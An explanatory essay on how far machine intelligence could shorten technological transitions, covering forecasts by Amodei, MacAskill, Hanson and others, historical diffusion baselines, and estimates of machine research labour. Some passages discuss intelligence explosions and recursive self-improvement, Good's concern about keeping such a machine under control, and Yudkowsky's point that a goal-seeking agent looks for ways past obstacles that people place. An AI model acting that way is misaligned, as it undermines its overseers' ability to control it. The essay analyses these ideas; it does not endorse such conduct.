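# How much machine intelligence could speed up technological transitions, and why people underestimate it

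## The claim and the terms it needs

A technological transition is the whole course of a technology from discovery, through development and construction, to general use. Many transitions have taken decades, but some writers on artificial intelligence argue that machines able to do human intellectual work could complete one in a few years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that such machines would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse judged it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress in general within a decade. By contrast, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on work with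 Sayash Kapoor, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

These people disagree about facts, but they also measure different things. Someone who counts inventions and someone who counts installed machines can reach different conclusions about the same ten years and both be right.

### Four stages and a speed-up factor

A technological transition has four stages. In discovery, somebody finds an effect or principle. In development, scientists and engineers turn it into a technology that works reliably. Building at scale means creating the factories, supply chains and networks needed to produce it in quantity. In adoption, people, firms and countries start using it and adapt their habits, rules and older equipment to it. Economists call this spread "diffusion". The stages don't always run in order, since engineers often have to return to the laboratory to fix problems that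 arise in the factory, but different things take up the time in each stage.

A technology can be held back during its development or after it works. Amodei notes that biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR, but that nobody turned it into a general gene-editing tool for another 25 years. He says nuclear power worked well technically, but that regulation and misplaced fear then reduced its effect.

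Machine labour is work, mainly intellectual, that AI systems do in place of people. The speed-up factor is the time a transition would take at the human pace divided by the time it takes with machine labour. This factor is limited by serial time, which is the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Extra workers cannot shorten serial time. For example, adding chemists does not make a battery age faster.

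Suppose a new battery material needs 20 years at the human pace. Thinking, coordination and waiting for people take 12 of those years, and machine labour does all of this ten times faster. The other eight years are serial time: ageing tests, construction, and the wait for old equipment to wear out.

| Stage | Human pace (years) | Work machines can take over | Serial time | With machine labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
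| Discovery | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Development | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Building at scale | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Adoption | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Whole transition | 20 | 12 | 8 | 9.2 |

The speed-up factor is 20 ÷ 9.2, or about 2.2. Infinitely fast machines would raise it only to 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole transition would have to take two years. The intellectual work would still take 1.2 years, so the eight serial years would have to shrink to less than ten months. Anyone who predicts a very large speed-up for this battery is therefore assuming, explicitly or not, that ageing tests and construction will also become much faster.

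### The argument, premise by premise

Different authors put the case differently, but most versions come down to four premises:

1. Much of a transition's duration is human thinking, coordination and waiting for people.
2. Machines of human level can be copied, run faster than people and work without rest.
3. So the parts of a transition that consist of human work and waiting will shrink.
4. What remains can itself be shortened or worked around.

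If all four hold, transitions that took decades could take years.

Measuring how much of past transitions was spent on work and how much on waiting would test the opening premise. Amodei offers something less systematic for biology. He asks whether the same few people keep making the major discoveries, which would point to skill rather than lengthy experiments, and whether a discovery could have come years earlier. CRISPR looks like a discovery that could have come sooner if someone had thought of it. But he chose his examples and doesn't count the discoveries that had to wait for a better instrument, so they are weaker evidence than a proper sample would be.

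The premise about machines is the easiest to measure. Researchers can count how many copies of a model the world's chips could run, compare their speed with people's, and see how long a piece of work they can finish unaided. Amodei sets a high standard, requiring a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. More copies help with work that can be divided into parts, while greater speed also helps when each thought depends on the one before. The term "human level" can also mislead, because a machine that beats experts at exam questions but loses track of what it is doing in a month-long project does not satisfy the premise.

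Premise 3 nearly follows from the first two, but it requires machines to take over coordination as well as thinking, and to cut the waiting. If a model drafts a design in an hour and the design then waits six weeks for a manager to review it, the six-week delay remains. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration, and compare a tenfold speed-up of technology alone to a century in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Evidence for the premise should come from whole projects that finished sooner, because speeding up one task may not change a project's end date.

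Most of the dispute is about the last premise, and the battery example shows why. Amodei gives examples of both shortening delays and working around them. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, and he argues that drugs with large effects generally need less testing. To work around a delay, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more general reason in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent with a goal looks for a way past an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium bricks does not push out a neutron-absorbing rod that a physicist has inserted. This is a reason to expect an agent to try to get past obstacles, though some attempts fail.

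Economists put the same question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as thinking, makes up for a shortage of another, such as experiments. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) treats substitutability as the key to whether runaway growth will occur, and proposes tests of whether the economy is approaching it.

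### Three claims that people run together

"AI will make everything go faster" can mean three things. The first is that AI itself improves faster because AI systems do AI research, and an intelligence explosion is the extreme form of this. The second is that technology in general improves faster. The third is that society's use of technology changes faster, so that new machines reach factories and new medicines reach clinics sooner. Faster progress in AI may not speed up technology in general, and faster progress in technology may not speed up its adoption.

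AI research happens largely on computers, where an experiment may take hours or days, while a drug trial takes years. So AI systems could become far better at designing their successors while progress in medicine or particle physics speeds up only a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect larger gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

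Technology in general could also outpace its use. Laboratories might produce good designs faster than hospitals, utilities and legislatures can deal with them. Amodei is less sure that AI can bring economic growth to poor countries than that it can invent things, because people constrain economies in so many ways. He makes an exception for medicine, where he thinks drugs generally get used once they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that a technology's effects on society emerge from its interactions with people, and that nobody can predict them from the technology alone.

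The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If an AI company finds that its researchers work twice as fast, that bears on how quickly AI improves, but it is weak evidence about how quickly power stations change.

### How the argument developed

The oldest well-known version of the claim covers only AI itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Every later version of the claim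 depends on this loop of machines designing better machines, but Good gave no reason why each round should yield as much as the one before. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) tried to explain why greater intelligence should speed up everything else. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection, which tests changes in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such mental trials at much higher speed would leave humans behind in the same way. His argument is an early form of premise 4, with thinking replacing slow trials. The analogy has a weakness, because a mental trial is only as good as the knowledge that goes into it, and people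 gained much of that knowledge through slow experiments.

Vinge also distinguished minds that are only faster from minds that are better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight. Without superhuman minds, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", meaning that technology would advance faster but people wouldn't put it to use any faster. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

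In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used historical trends to make two estimates of when economic growth might next speed up sharply, and they differed by about a century. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, described world economic history as a series of steady growth modes, each faster than the last. The current mode doubles output about every 15 years. If the pattern holds, he wrote, the economy might move within about 50 years to a mode that doubles output in between one month and four years. The precedent is the Industrial Revolution. A later article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts the doubling time before it at about 900 years, so growth became about 60 times faster. History offers very few such jumps to generalise from. In another paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), Hanson read historical trends as placing a fast mode roughly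 a century and a half away.

His other direction was a model of the cause. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced it that September, and a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works it through. Output depends on general technology, labour, computers and other capital. In steady growth,

growth = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) ÷ (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* the growth of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* stand for how much output depends on labour, on other capital and on computers. Hanson sets *a* at 1% a year and *h* at 1.5%, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 34.7%. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, the economy grows by (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and doubles every 16 years.

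If machines become cheap enough to do any human job, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, raising their weight to 0.27. The growth rate is then (1 + 9.4) ÷ 0.23, or 45% a year, which means a doubling every 18 months. If the weights are a fifth higher, and general technology is adjusted to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time drops below six months. Growth jumps because the supply of workers no longer depends on human births. Firms can make as many machine workers as they want, at a cost that falls as fast as the price of computers.

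In this model, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years, both before and after growth speeds up. The economy grows ten times faster with no intelligence explosion and no speed-up in research, so this is another case where one of the three claims holds without the other two. The result depends on Hanson's assumption that people can produce every kind of capital instantly and put it to use at once, which sets the time for building at scale to zero. It also depends on how much work only humans can do. If those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the economy's doubling time is 27 months instead of 18.

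Yudkowsky insisted that Good's thesis is different from this kind of economic speed-up. To give people a quantity to argue about for Good's loop, he proposed the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from investing its improvements in itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, where *k* is how many neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For machine intelligence, he sketched a "fizzle" (*k* below 1), a "combustion" (*k* just above 1) in which the world economy gradually speeds up, and an "explosion" (*k* well above 1).

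At a *k* of 1.0006, the reactor's neutron level took two minutes to double only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The length of each round matters as much as the return on it, so an AI that can improve by rewriting its own software could move far faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the value of *k* for machine minds, and said he meant the reactor as an illustration, not an argument by analogy.

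Amodei applies the argument to particular diseases and laboratory methods. He thinks that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century", a phrase that covers biology and medicine but not most other technology. He expects this speedup to begin only once the powerful machines exist. He keeps his estimate near tenfold, and calls his numbers guesses, because experiments and hardware take time and need repeating. For the same reason he doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one, and he lists several other limits on what intelligence can do. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he himself raises the worry that such claims can sound like propaganda.

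MacAskill and Moorhouse widened the claim again, from biology to technology as a whole, and supported it with a calculation based on growth in AI research effort. To show what living through a century of change in a decade would be like, they imagined the century after 1925 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted 31 hours. They also distinguished between an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion, in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. The last term is about building at scale and barely covers adoption.

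Their headline figure, a century of progress in a decade, is an average across fields. By their own account, it could hold with no progress at all in medicine if mathematics, computer science and similar fields moved fast enough. The speed-up for any particular technology, such as batteries, therefore has to be worked out separately.

### What the main opponents deny

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the loop in Good's argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that no one has given strong enough evidence that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He gives several reasons to expect the opposite, including that good ideas get harder to find. He sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration.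 He could be entirely right about runaway intelligence and Hanson's economy could still double every 18 months, because it needs no machine smarter than a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on adoption. They argue that people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, however good the models get. This is compatible with rapid gains inside AI laboratories, and even with a run of new inventions.

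*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, takes a middle position. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence in this outcome is unwarranted. It leaves open how strictly governments will regulate, how much physical bottlenecks will limit growth, how much superhuman abilities are worth economically, and how fast automation can proceed.

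## How long past transitions took, and when they went faster

The battery example assumed a transition of 20 years at the human pace. For a real technology, that baseline has to come from history. It is the numerator of the speed-up factor, so doubling the baseline doubles the reported speed-up.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A baseline for how long transitions take depends on which events mark the start and end, which country is measured, and whether one counts new sales or everything in use. For cars, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) measures 69 years, from the first vehicle to run on a combustion engine in 1885 to 1954, when the number of American household vehicles reached 20% of its peak. It reached that threshold so late because the market grew through most of the twentieth century. *Apples, oranges,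 and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) cites 12 years for cars to go from 10% to 90% in replacing horses. The 69 years include two decades of development before the Model T and a long rise in incomes that let more families buy a car, both of which the 12-year figure excludes.

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the technology's share *s* of its market at time *t* is

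*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the moment it reaches half the market and *b* sets the pace. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 ÷ *b* years, going from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 ÷ *b*, and going from 1% to 25% takes 3.5 ÷ *b*. These figures let a reader convert a result from one pair of thresholds to another, as long as the curve really is logistic. That is not always so. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies stop following the logistic pattern once the count includes how intensively people use them.

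### What the main studies found

Gross and colleagues' sample of 13 technologies would be a natural starting point for estimating how long a single technology takes in a leading country. They timed each one from the first laboratory prototype to 20% of peak use. The median was 32 years, and the fastest, the LCD television, took 20. Development before market launch and spread afterwards each had a median of 18 years. The median was 27 years for consumer products that replaced an older one, 35.5 for products that needed a new market, and 43 for ways of generating electricity.

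Solar panels took 55 years in Germany, 37 of them before the first commercial supply to the grid. That count starts with a silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, so it leaves out the early science. Physicists had known since the late 1870s that light could produce a current in selenium. Efficient gas-fired power stations took 46 years in Britain, but for 15 of those years a European rule restricted the use of gas for electricity. After the restriction ended, they reached the threshold in five years.

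The groups are small, with only four technologies in two of them, and the sample leaves out technologies that failed. Recent products also look faster than they should, because the latest count stands in for the peak where a market is still growing, and a product reaches 20% of that count sooner than 20% of the eventual peak.

The best-known figures for worldwide spread come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Comin and Hobijn estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. They inferred it from the curve of each country's use, which is steep soon after adoption and flattens later. The estimates were plausible and precise for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs, with a mean lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The published version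 (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the mean at 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, finds 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

An average like this combines countries that adopted a technology early with countries that adopted it late. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, those lags range from 25 to 171 years. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation in lags, compared with 18% for differences between countries.

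Lags have also shortened. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years sooner. Some of this shortening could arise because the data end in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 cannot show a lag of more than 20 years. But the rate of shortening is almost the same before and after 1950, and the cut-off affects older technologies much less. The trend can't continue for long, because a lag of 15 years would shrink to zero for technologies invented 35 years later.

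Early adoption also doesn't guarantee wide use. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that poor countries had caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but had fallen further behind in how much they use them.

### The dispute over fast energy transitions

The longest estimates come from energy, though whether they are misleading is disputed. The geographer Vaclav Smil holds that energy transitions always take decades. *The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) uses his figures to report that coal passed a quarter of world energy supply in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines in England. Oil passed the same mark in 1953, about nine decades after the first commercial American well. *Historical energy transitions* (Fouquet, 2016) found that even the fastest transition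 within a single sector took 30 years. Fouquet's earlier study, *The slow search for solutions*, found that between 1500 and 1920 the whole chain of innovation took more than 100 years on average, and diffusion nearly 50.

Sovacool collected ten cases that went much faster, taking between one and 16 years to go from 1% to 25% of a market. One of them is Ontario's coal phase-out, in which coal's share fell rather than rose. Nuclear electricity in France took 11 years, natural gas in the Netherlands took ten, and oil in Kuwait took two. Large transitions could also be fast. China's programme for better cooking stoves took eight years and reached more than half a billion people. Indonesia's switch from kerosene to gas stoves took three years, with the government giving households a free stove and a first cylinder of gas and cutting the kerosene subsidy.

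Grubler and colleagues objected, among other things, that these cases count new sales rather than everything in use. By 2009 about 90% of new cars in Brazil could run on ethanol as well as petrol, but a year later such cars were only 40% of those registered. Catalytic converters went into every new American car within about a year of regulation, but they took 20 years to reach 98% of the whole fleet. Pollution and fuel use depend on all the cars on the road.

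They also object to the 25% threshold, because historians usually use 50%, and they would double Sovacool's times to make them comparable. Doubling looks like too much, because on the logistic curve they use themselves, reaching 50% takes only about a third longer than reaching 25%. That would turn France's 11 years into about 14 or 15.

Their objection about the starting point is stronger. Measuring from 1% of the market leaves out what they call the formative phase, in which engineers and early customers find out how to make a technology work in practice. Across 16 energy technologies, this phase lasted 22 years on average. Many of the fast cases also came late in a technology's life, in places that could copy what others had learned. People also write more about successes than failures. India, for example, made many attempts to change household fuels, but none led to a transition comparable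 to China's or Indonesia's.

Grubler and his co-authors argue that transitions are slow because many parts must change together. Replacing steam locomotives on existing track took 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union. (Times are from 10% to 90%.) Improving the track took 26 and 27 years, respectively. Building the railway networks took 54 years in the United States, and 37 and 44 years in two Soviet waves. The growth of all transport networks together took 80 years in both countries. These times are surprisingly similar for a market economy and a planned one. A comparison of only two countries is suggestive at best, but it casts some doubt on the idea that better decisions at the top would have been enough to speed up the transitions.

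### What electrification spent its decades on

Totals like these don't show how much of the time more intellectual work could have saved, but the details of a single transition can help. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared computers, which had by then done little for measured productivity, with the electrification of American industry.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on David's work, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories around 1900, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share of factory drive reached about half only around 1920, and most of the productivity gain came in the following decade.

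Working generators and motors existed well before 1900, so this delay came from how factories used them, not from discovery or basic development. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* recounts that this barely raised productivity. The gains came when every machine got its own motor. Factories no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so architects could design lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them.

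Very little of this waited for somebody to have the idea. Engineers were already arguing for individual motors in the 1890s, as Warren Devine showed in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Other things took the time:

- **Old equipment.** A factory owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to keep them, so the new layout spread mainly through new factories.
- **Construction.** Power companies had to build larger stations and networks before bought electricity became cheap enough for most manufacturers.
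- **Learning.** Architects, electricians and managers had to find out how to plan and run a different kind of factory, and they learned much of it by doing it.

David's account does not divide the forty years among these causes, so any percentages would be guesses. Ten times as many engineers in 1900 could have drawn up plans for every factory in the country, and probably shortened the learning a good deal. But they would not have made bricklaying any faster, and a five-year-old steam engine would still have had most of its working life left.

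Steam engines wore out slowly, but their owners could have scrapped them early if the new layout had been profitable enough, and better engineering might have made it so. How long old equipment survives depends partly on how good the alternative is. Electrification doesn't show how much a better alternative speeds up replacement, and some economists doubt that electrification has much in common with computing. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison with further evidence.

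### What crash programmes could and could not shorten

A crash programme gets exceptional money, staff and priority to finish early. They are the nearest thing in history to a test of what a sudden supply of extra labour does, but the test is imperfect because governments usually also relax rules and guarantee a buyer.

American yards built cargo ships called Liberty ships in large numbers during the Second World War. The first took about 244 days from keel to delivery in 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks, nearly six times faster. Earlier builders had riveted ships together plate by plate on the slipway, but these yards welded large sections under cover and then joined them on the slipway. One yard assembled a ship in under five days, but it did this for publicity and had prepared the sections beforehand.

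The Liberty ship builders adapted a British design and chose an old type of steam engine that many firms could make, so the programme needed hardly any discovery or development. It did need steel, and in July 1942 the government cancelled a huge new yard in New Orleans because of a steel shortage that more shipbuilders would not have fixed. Some hulls cracked, a few right through. Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) showed that extra investment in the yards explained a good part of the fall in construction times, which economists had long treated as a classic case of workers learning on the job.

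The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, shows how fast development can go. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. The American army took over the project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery. There is no normal development time for an atomic bomb to compare this with, but the median of 18 years from prototype to market in the sample of 13 technologies is a rough guide to peacetime development. That count starts at the prototype, which comes later than the discovery of an effect.

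The Manhattan Project saved time by pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once and by starting to build enormous plants before the research behind them was finished. At its peak it employed well over 100,000 people, most of them in construction and plant operation. The machines that separated uranium still needed many months to collect enough for a single weapon. Before the project began, physicists had spent decades working out the structure of the atom, and the British had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

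Civilian nuclear power, which had to compete with coal, took far longer than the atomic bomb, which had one customer willing to pay almost any price. According to Gross and colleagues, nuclear power was invented in 1941, entered commercial use in France in 1959, and reached 20% of its peak French capacity in 1980. The wartime effort did help in the early years. Among the 16 energy technologies that Grubler and colleagues discuss, nuclear power, jet aircraft and a method of refining oil all had relatively short formative phases and military buyers who cared little about price.

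COVID-19 vaccines are the closest example we have to a test of how fast a whole transition can go. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. The American company Moderna first gave its vaccine to a volunteer in March, and American regulators authorised it in December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, and ten years or more was common.

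Designing the vaccine took days. To save time, companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally have run one after another, and governments risked money by paying for doses before anybody knew whether the vaccines worked. The trials still had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease, and regulators wanted about two months of observation after the last dose. The wait for infections was short because the disease was spreading widely, and it would be longer for a vaccine against a rare disease.

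The eleven months followed at least 15 years of preparation. In 2005, researchers had found how to alter RNA so the body tolerates it better. Others had developed the fatty particles that carry it into cells, and researchers studying a related coronavirus had learned how to stabilise the protein the vaccine imitates. Adoption was uneven. At the end of 2021, only about one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose.

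People remember these three programmes because they worked, so they are not typical. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing within about two years, but forty years later none had been approved. In 1980 the United States set up a corporation to produce two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992, but oil prices fell and Congress closed it in the mid-1980s. Even in 2020, the drug company Merck took two COVID vaccines into trials, and it later gave up on both.

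The successes all began when the basic science was largely ready and a buyer was waiting. In that situation, money and labour seem able to cut development or construction time by a factor of about four to ten. The AIDS vaccine is a reason not to expect the same speedup when nobody yet knows what would work.

### Whether growth itself has sped up before

If technological progress as a whole has changed pace before, a baseline from the past two centuries might describe only one period. Hanson's sequence of growth modes contains one jump before the Industrial Revolution, from hunting to farming. In the age of hunting, the human population, and the economy with it, doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming cut the economy's doubling time to about 900 years, making growth nearly 300 times faster. The jumps to farming and to industry were both far larger than tenfold, but describing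 them gives no reason to expect another.

Michael Kremer offered a reason in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology also fed more people, who had more ideas in turn. If *p* is the population and *k* a constant, then in the simplest form of his model

growth rate of *p* = *k* × *p*

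A population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The total never exceeds 2,000 years, however many doublings follow, so on paper the population becomes infinite on a fixed date.

Kremer found that growth rates and population rose together over most of the past million years. He also had a kind of natural experiment, because rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world when the ice sheets melted. By about 1500, the larger of these regions had more advanced technology, though geography and crops could also explain some of that.

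This pattern broke in the 1960s, when the growth rate of the world's population began to fall because richer families have fewer children, though the population itself has kept rising. Machine workers could restore the link between more output and more minds.

David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a more flexible curve of the same family, with random shocks, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. The curve's central path reaches infinity in 2047. He offered this as a sign that a world economy with these feedbacks is unstable, not as a literal forecast, since output can't be infinite. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the fitted curve predicts.

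Ben Garfinkel disputed this approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that population and output figures for most of the ancient world are close to guesswork, so a smooth curve through them proves little. The more reliable data show a large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which could have come from either a steady acceleration over thousands of years or a single change with its own causes.

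Garfinkel's criticism of the fits seems right, but Kremer's mechanism is still possible, and the Industrial Revolution is still one good example of growth becoming many times faster. A general acceleration has therefore happened before, but the data are far too weak to support a date read off the curve, and they don't provide a baseline for batteries.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. The best reference class for a single technology depends mostly on how much else has to change along with that technology.

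| Kind of transition | What the clock covers | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven technology, often in a late or small market | 1% to 25% of the market | 1 to 16 | Sovacool |
| New consumer product that replaces an older one | Prototype to 20% of peak use | 27 (median) | Gross and colleagues |
| Consumer product that needs a new market | Prototype to 20% of peak use | 35.5 (median) | Gross and colleagues |
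| New way of generating electricity | Prototype to 20% of peak capacity | 43 (median) | Gross and colleagues |
| Spread across the world's countries | Invention to adoption in a country | 45 (mean) | Comin and Hobijn |
| New railway network | 10% to 90% of final length | 37 to 54 | Grubler and colleagues |

A better battery that fits into existing products belongs in the row for replacements. Lithium-ion batteries for consumer electronics took the median time of 27 years, including 12 before they went on sale. The 20 years in the battery example are therefore at the fast end for a replacement. If the new battery needed different vehicles and a new charging network, the time for a replacement would be too short an estimate.

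How a transition is measured can change the baseline by a factor of three or more, even for one technology in one country. French nuclear power took 39 years from invention, 21 from first commercial use, and 11 from 1% to 25% of the market. Suppose somebody forecasts that, with machine labour, a new type of reactor will go from invention to 20% of its peak in ten years. That is 3.9 times as fast as the 39-year baseline, but only 1.1 times as fast as the 11-year one, because the 11 years began when the reactors already worked.

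If a government would treat a technology as an emergency anyway, any speed-up from machine intelligence should be measured against what people achieve in a crash programme. A vaccine that arrived six months into the next pandemic would look 20 times faster than the usual ten years, but less than twice as fast as people managed in 2020.

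## How much work machines could supply

History shows how long technological transitions take when people do the work. To estimate the pace with machine labour, a forecaster first needs to know how much work the machines could do. The usual measure is effective research labour, the number of human researchers it would take to match the output of a given mix of people and machines.

### From computing power to workers

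Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so dividing the operations that a company's chips can do in a day by the operations per token gives the tokens they can produce in a day. The rest of the calculation is:

copies = tokens the chips can produce per day ÷ tokens one copy produces per day

gross labour = copies × speed × hours × quality

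net labour = gross labour × share that succeeds × share that nobody duplicates

| Term | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the chips | tokens per day | 10 trillion |
| Output of one copy | tokens per day | 7.2 million |
| Copies | copies running at once | 1.4 million |
| Speed | hours of human work per hour of running | 0.96 |
| Hours | machine hours per human working hour | 3 |
| Quality | value relative to a person's work on the same task | 1 |
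| Gross labour | human researchers | 4 million |
| Success | share of attempted work | 0.35 |
| Not duplicated | share of successful work | 0.5 |
| Net labour | human researchers | 700,000 |

The capacity is an estimate for OpenAI from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The success rate comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and applies to research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. For the speed, the example assumes that each copy writes 83 tokens a second and needs 2.5 million tokens to do a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a range of 800,000 to 8 million for the tokens GPT-5, a 2025 model, needs to do a day of human work on software tasks. The values for quality and duplication are guesses.

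The speed of a single copy doesn't affect the total here. If each copy ran twice as fast, the same chips could run only half as many copies. The gross figure is 10 trillion tokens divided by 2.5 million. This already accounts for speed and hours, so multiplying by them again would count them twice.

Chan and colleagues conclude that one developer's computing could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. In their supplementary material, they divide the same 10 trillion tokens by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They use fewer tokens per day of work than the example does and don't discount for failures or duplication.

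Their estimate assumes that an expert-level system will need about as much computing to run as today's systems. If it needed ten times as much, the estimate would fall from 20 million to 2 million. They also count the tokens that models produced in benchmark runs of up to eight hours as a researcher's day of work, and they include all the computing that OpenAI uses to run models, which would leave none for its customers. "Millions" is a reasonable order of magnitude for machines that can do the whole job, but those machines don't exist yet.

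Other methods give very different answers. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same chips' computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gave only about 100,000. Forecasts also vary. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay, put the eventual number at perhaps 100 million, while Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's workforce will reach tens and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

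At OpenAI, today's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) contribute far less to researchers' work than such counts suggest. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At $10 per million tokens, Epoch AI's price for GPT-5, that buys 240 million tokens, or nearly 100 days of human work in the example's terms. But when OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That implies six people with agents are worth ten without, a gain of two-thirds. Prices vary by model, and agents spend many tokens rereading material, so the figure of 100 days could easily be ten times too high, but even 10 days would greatly overstate what the agents contribute.

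### How reliability changes the count

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. Its main figure is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

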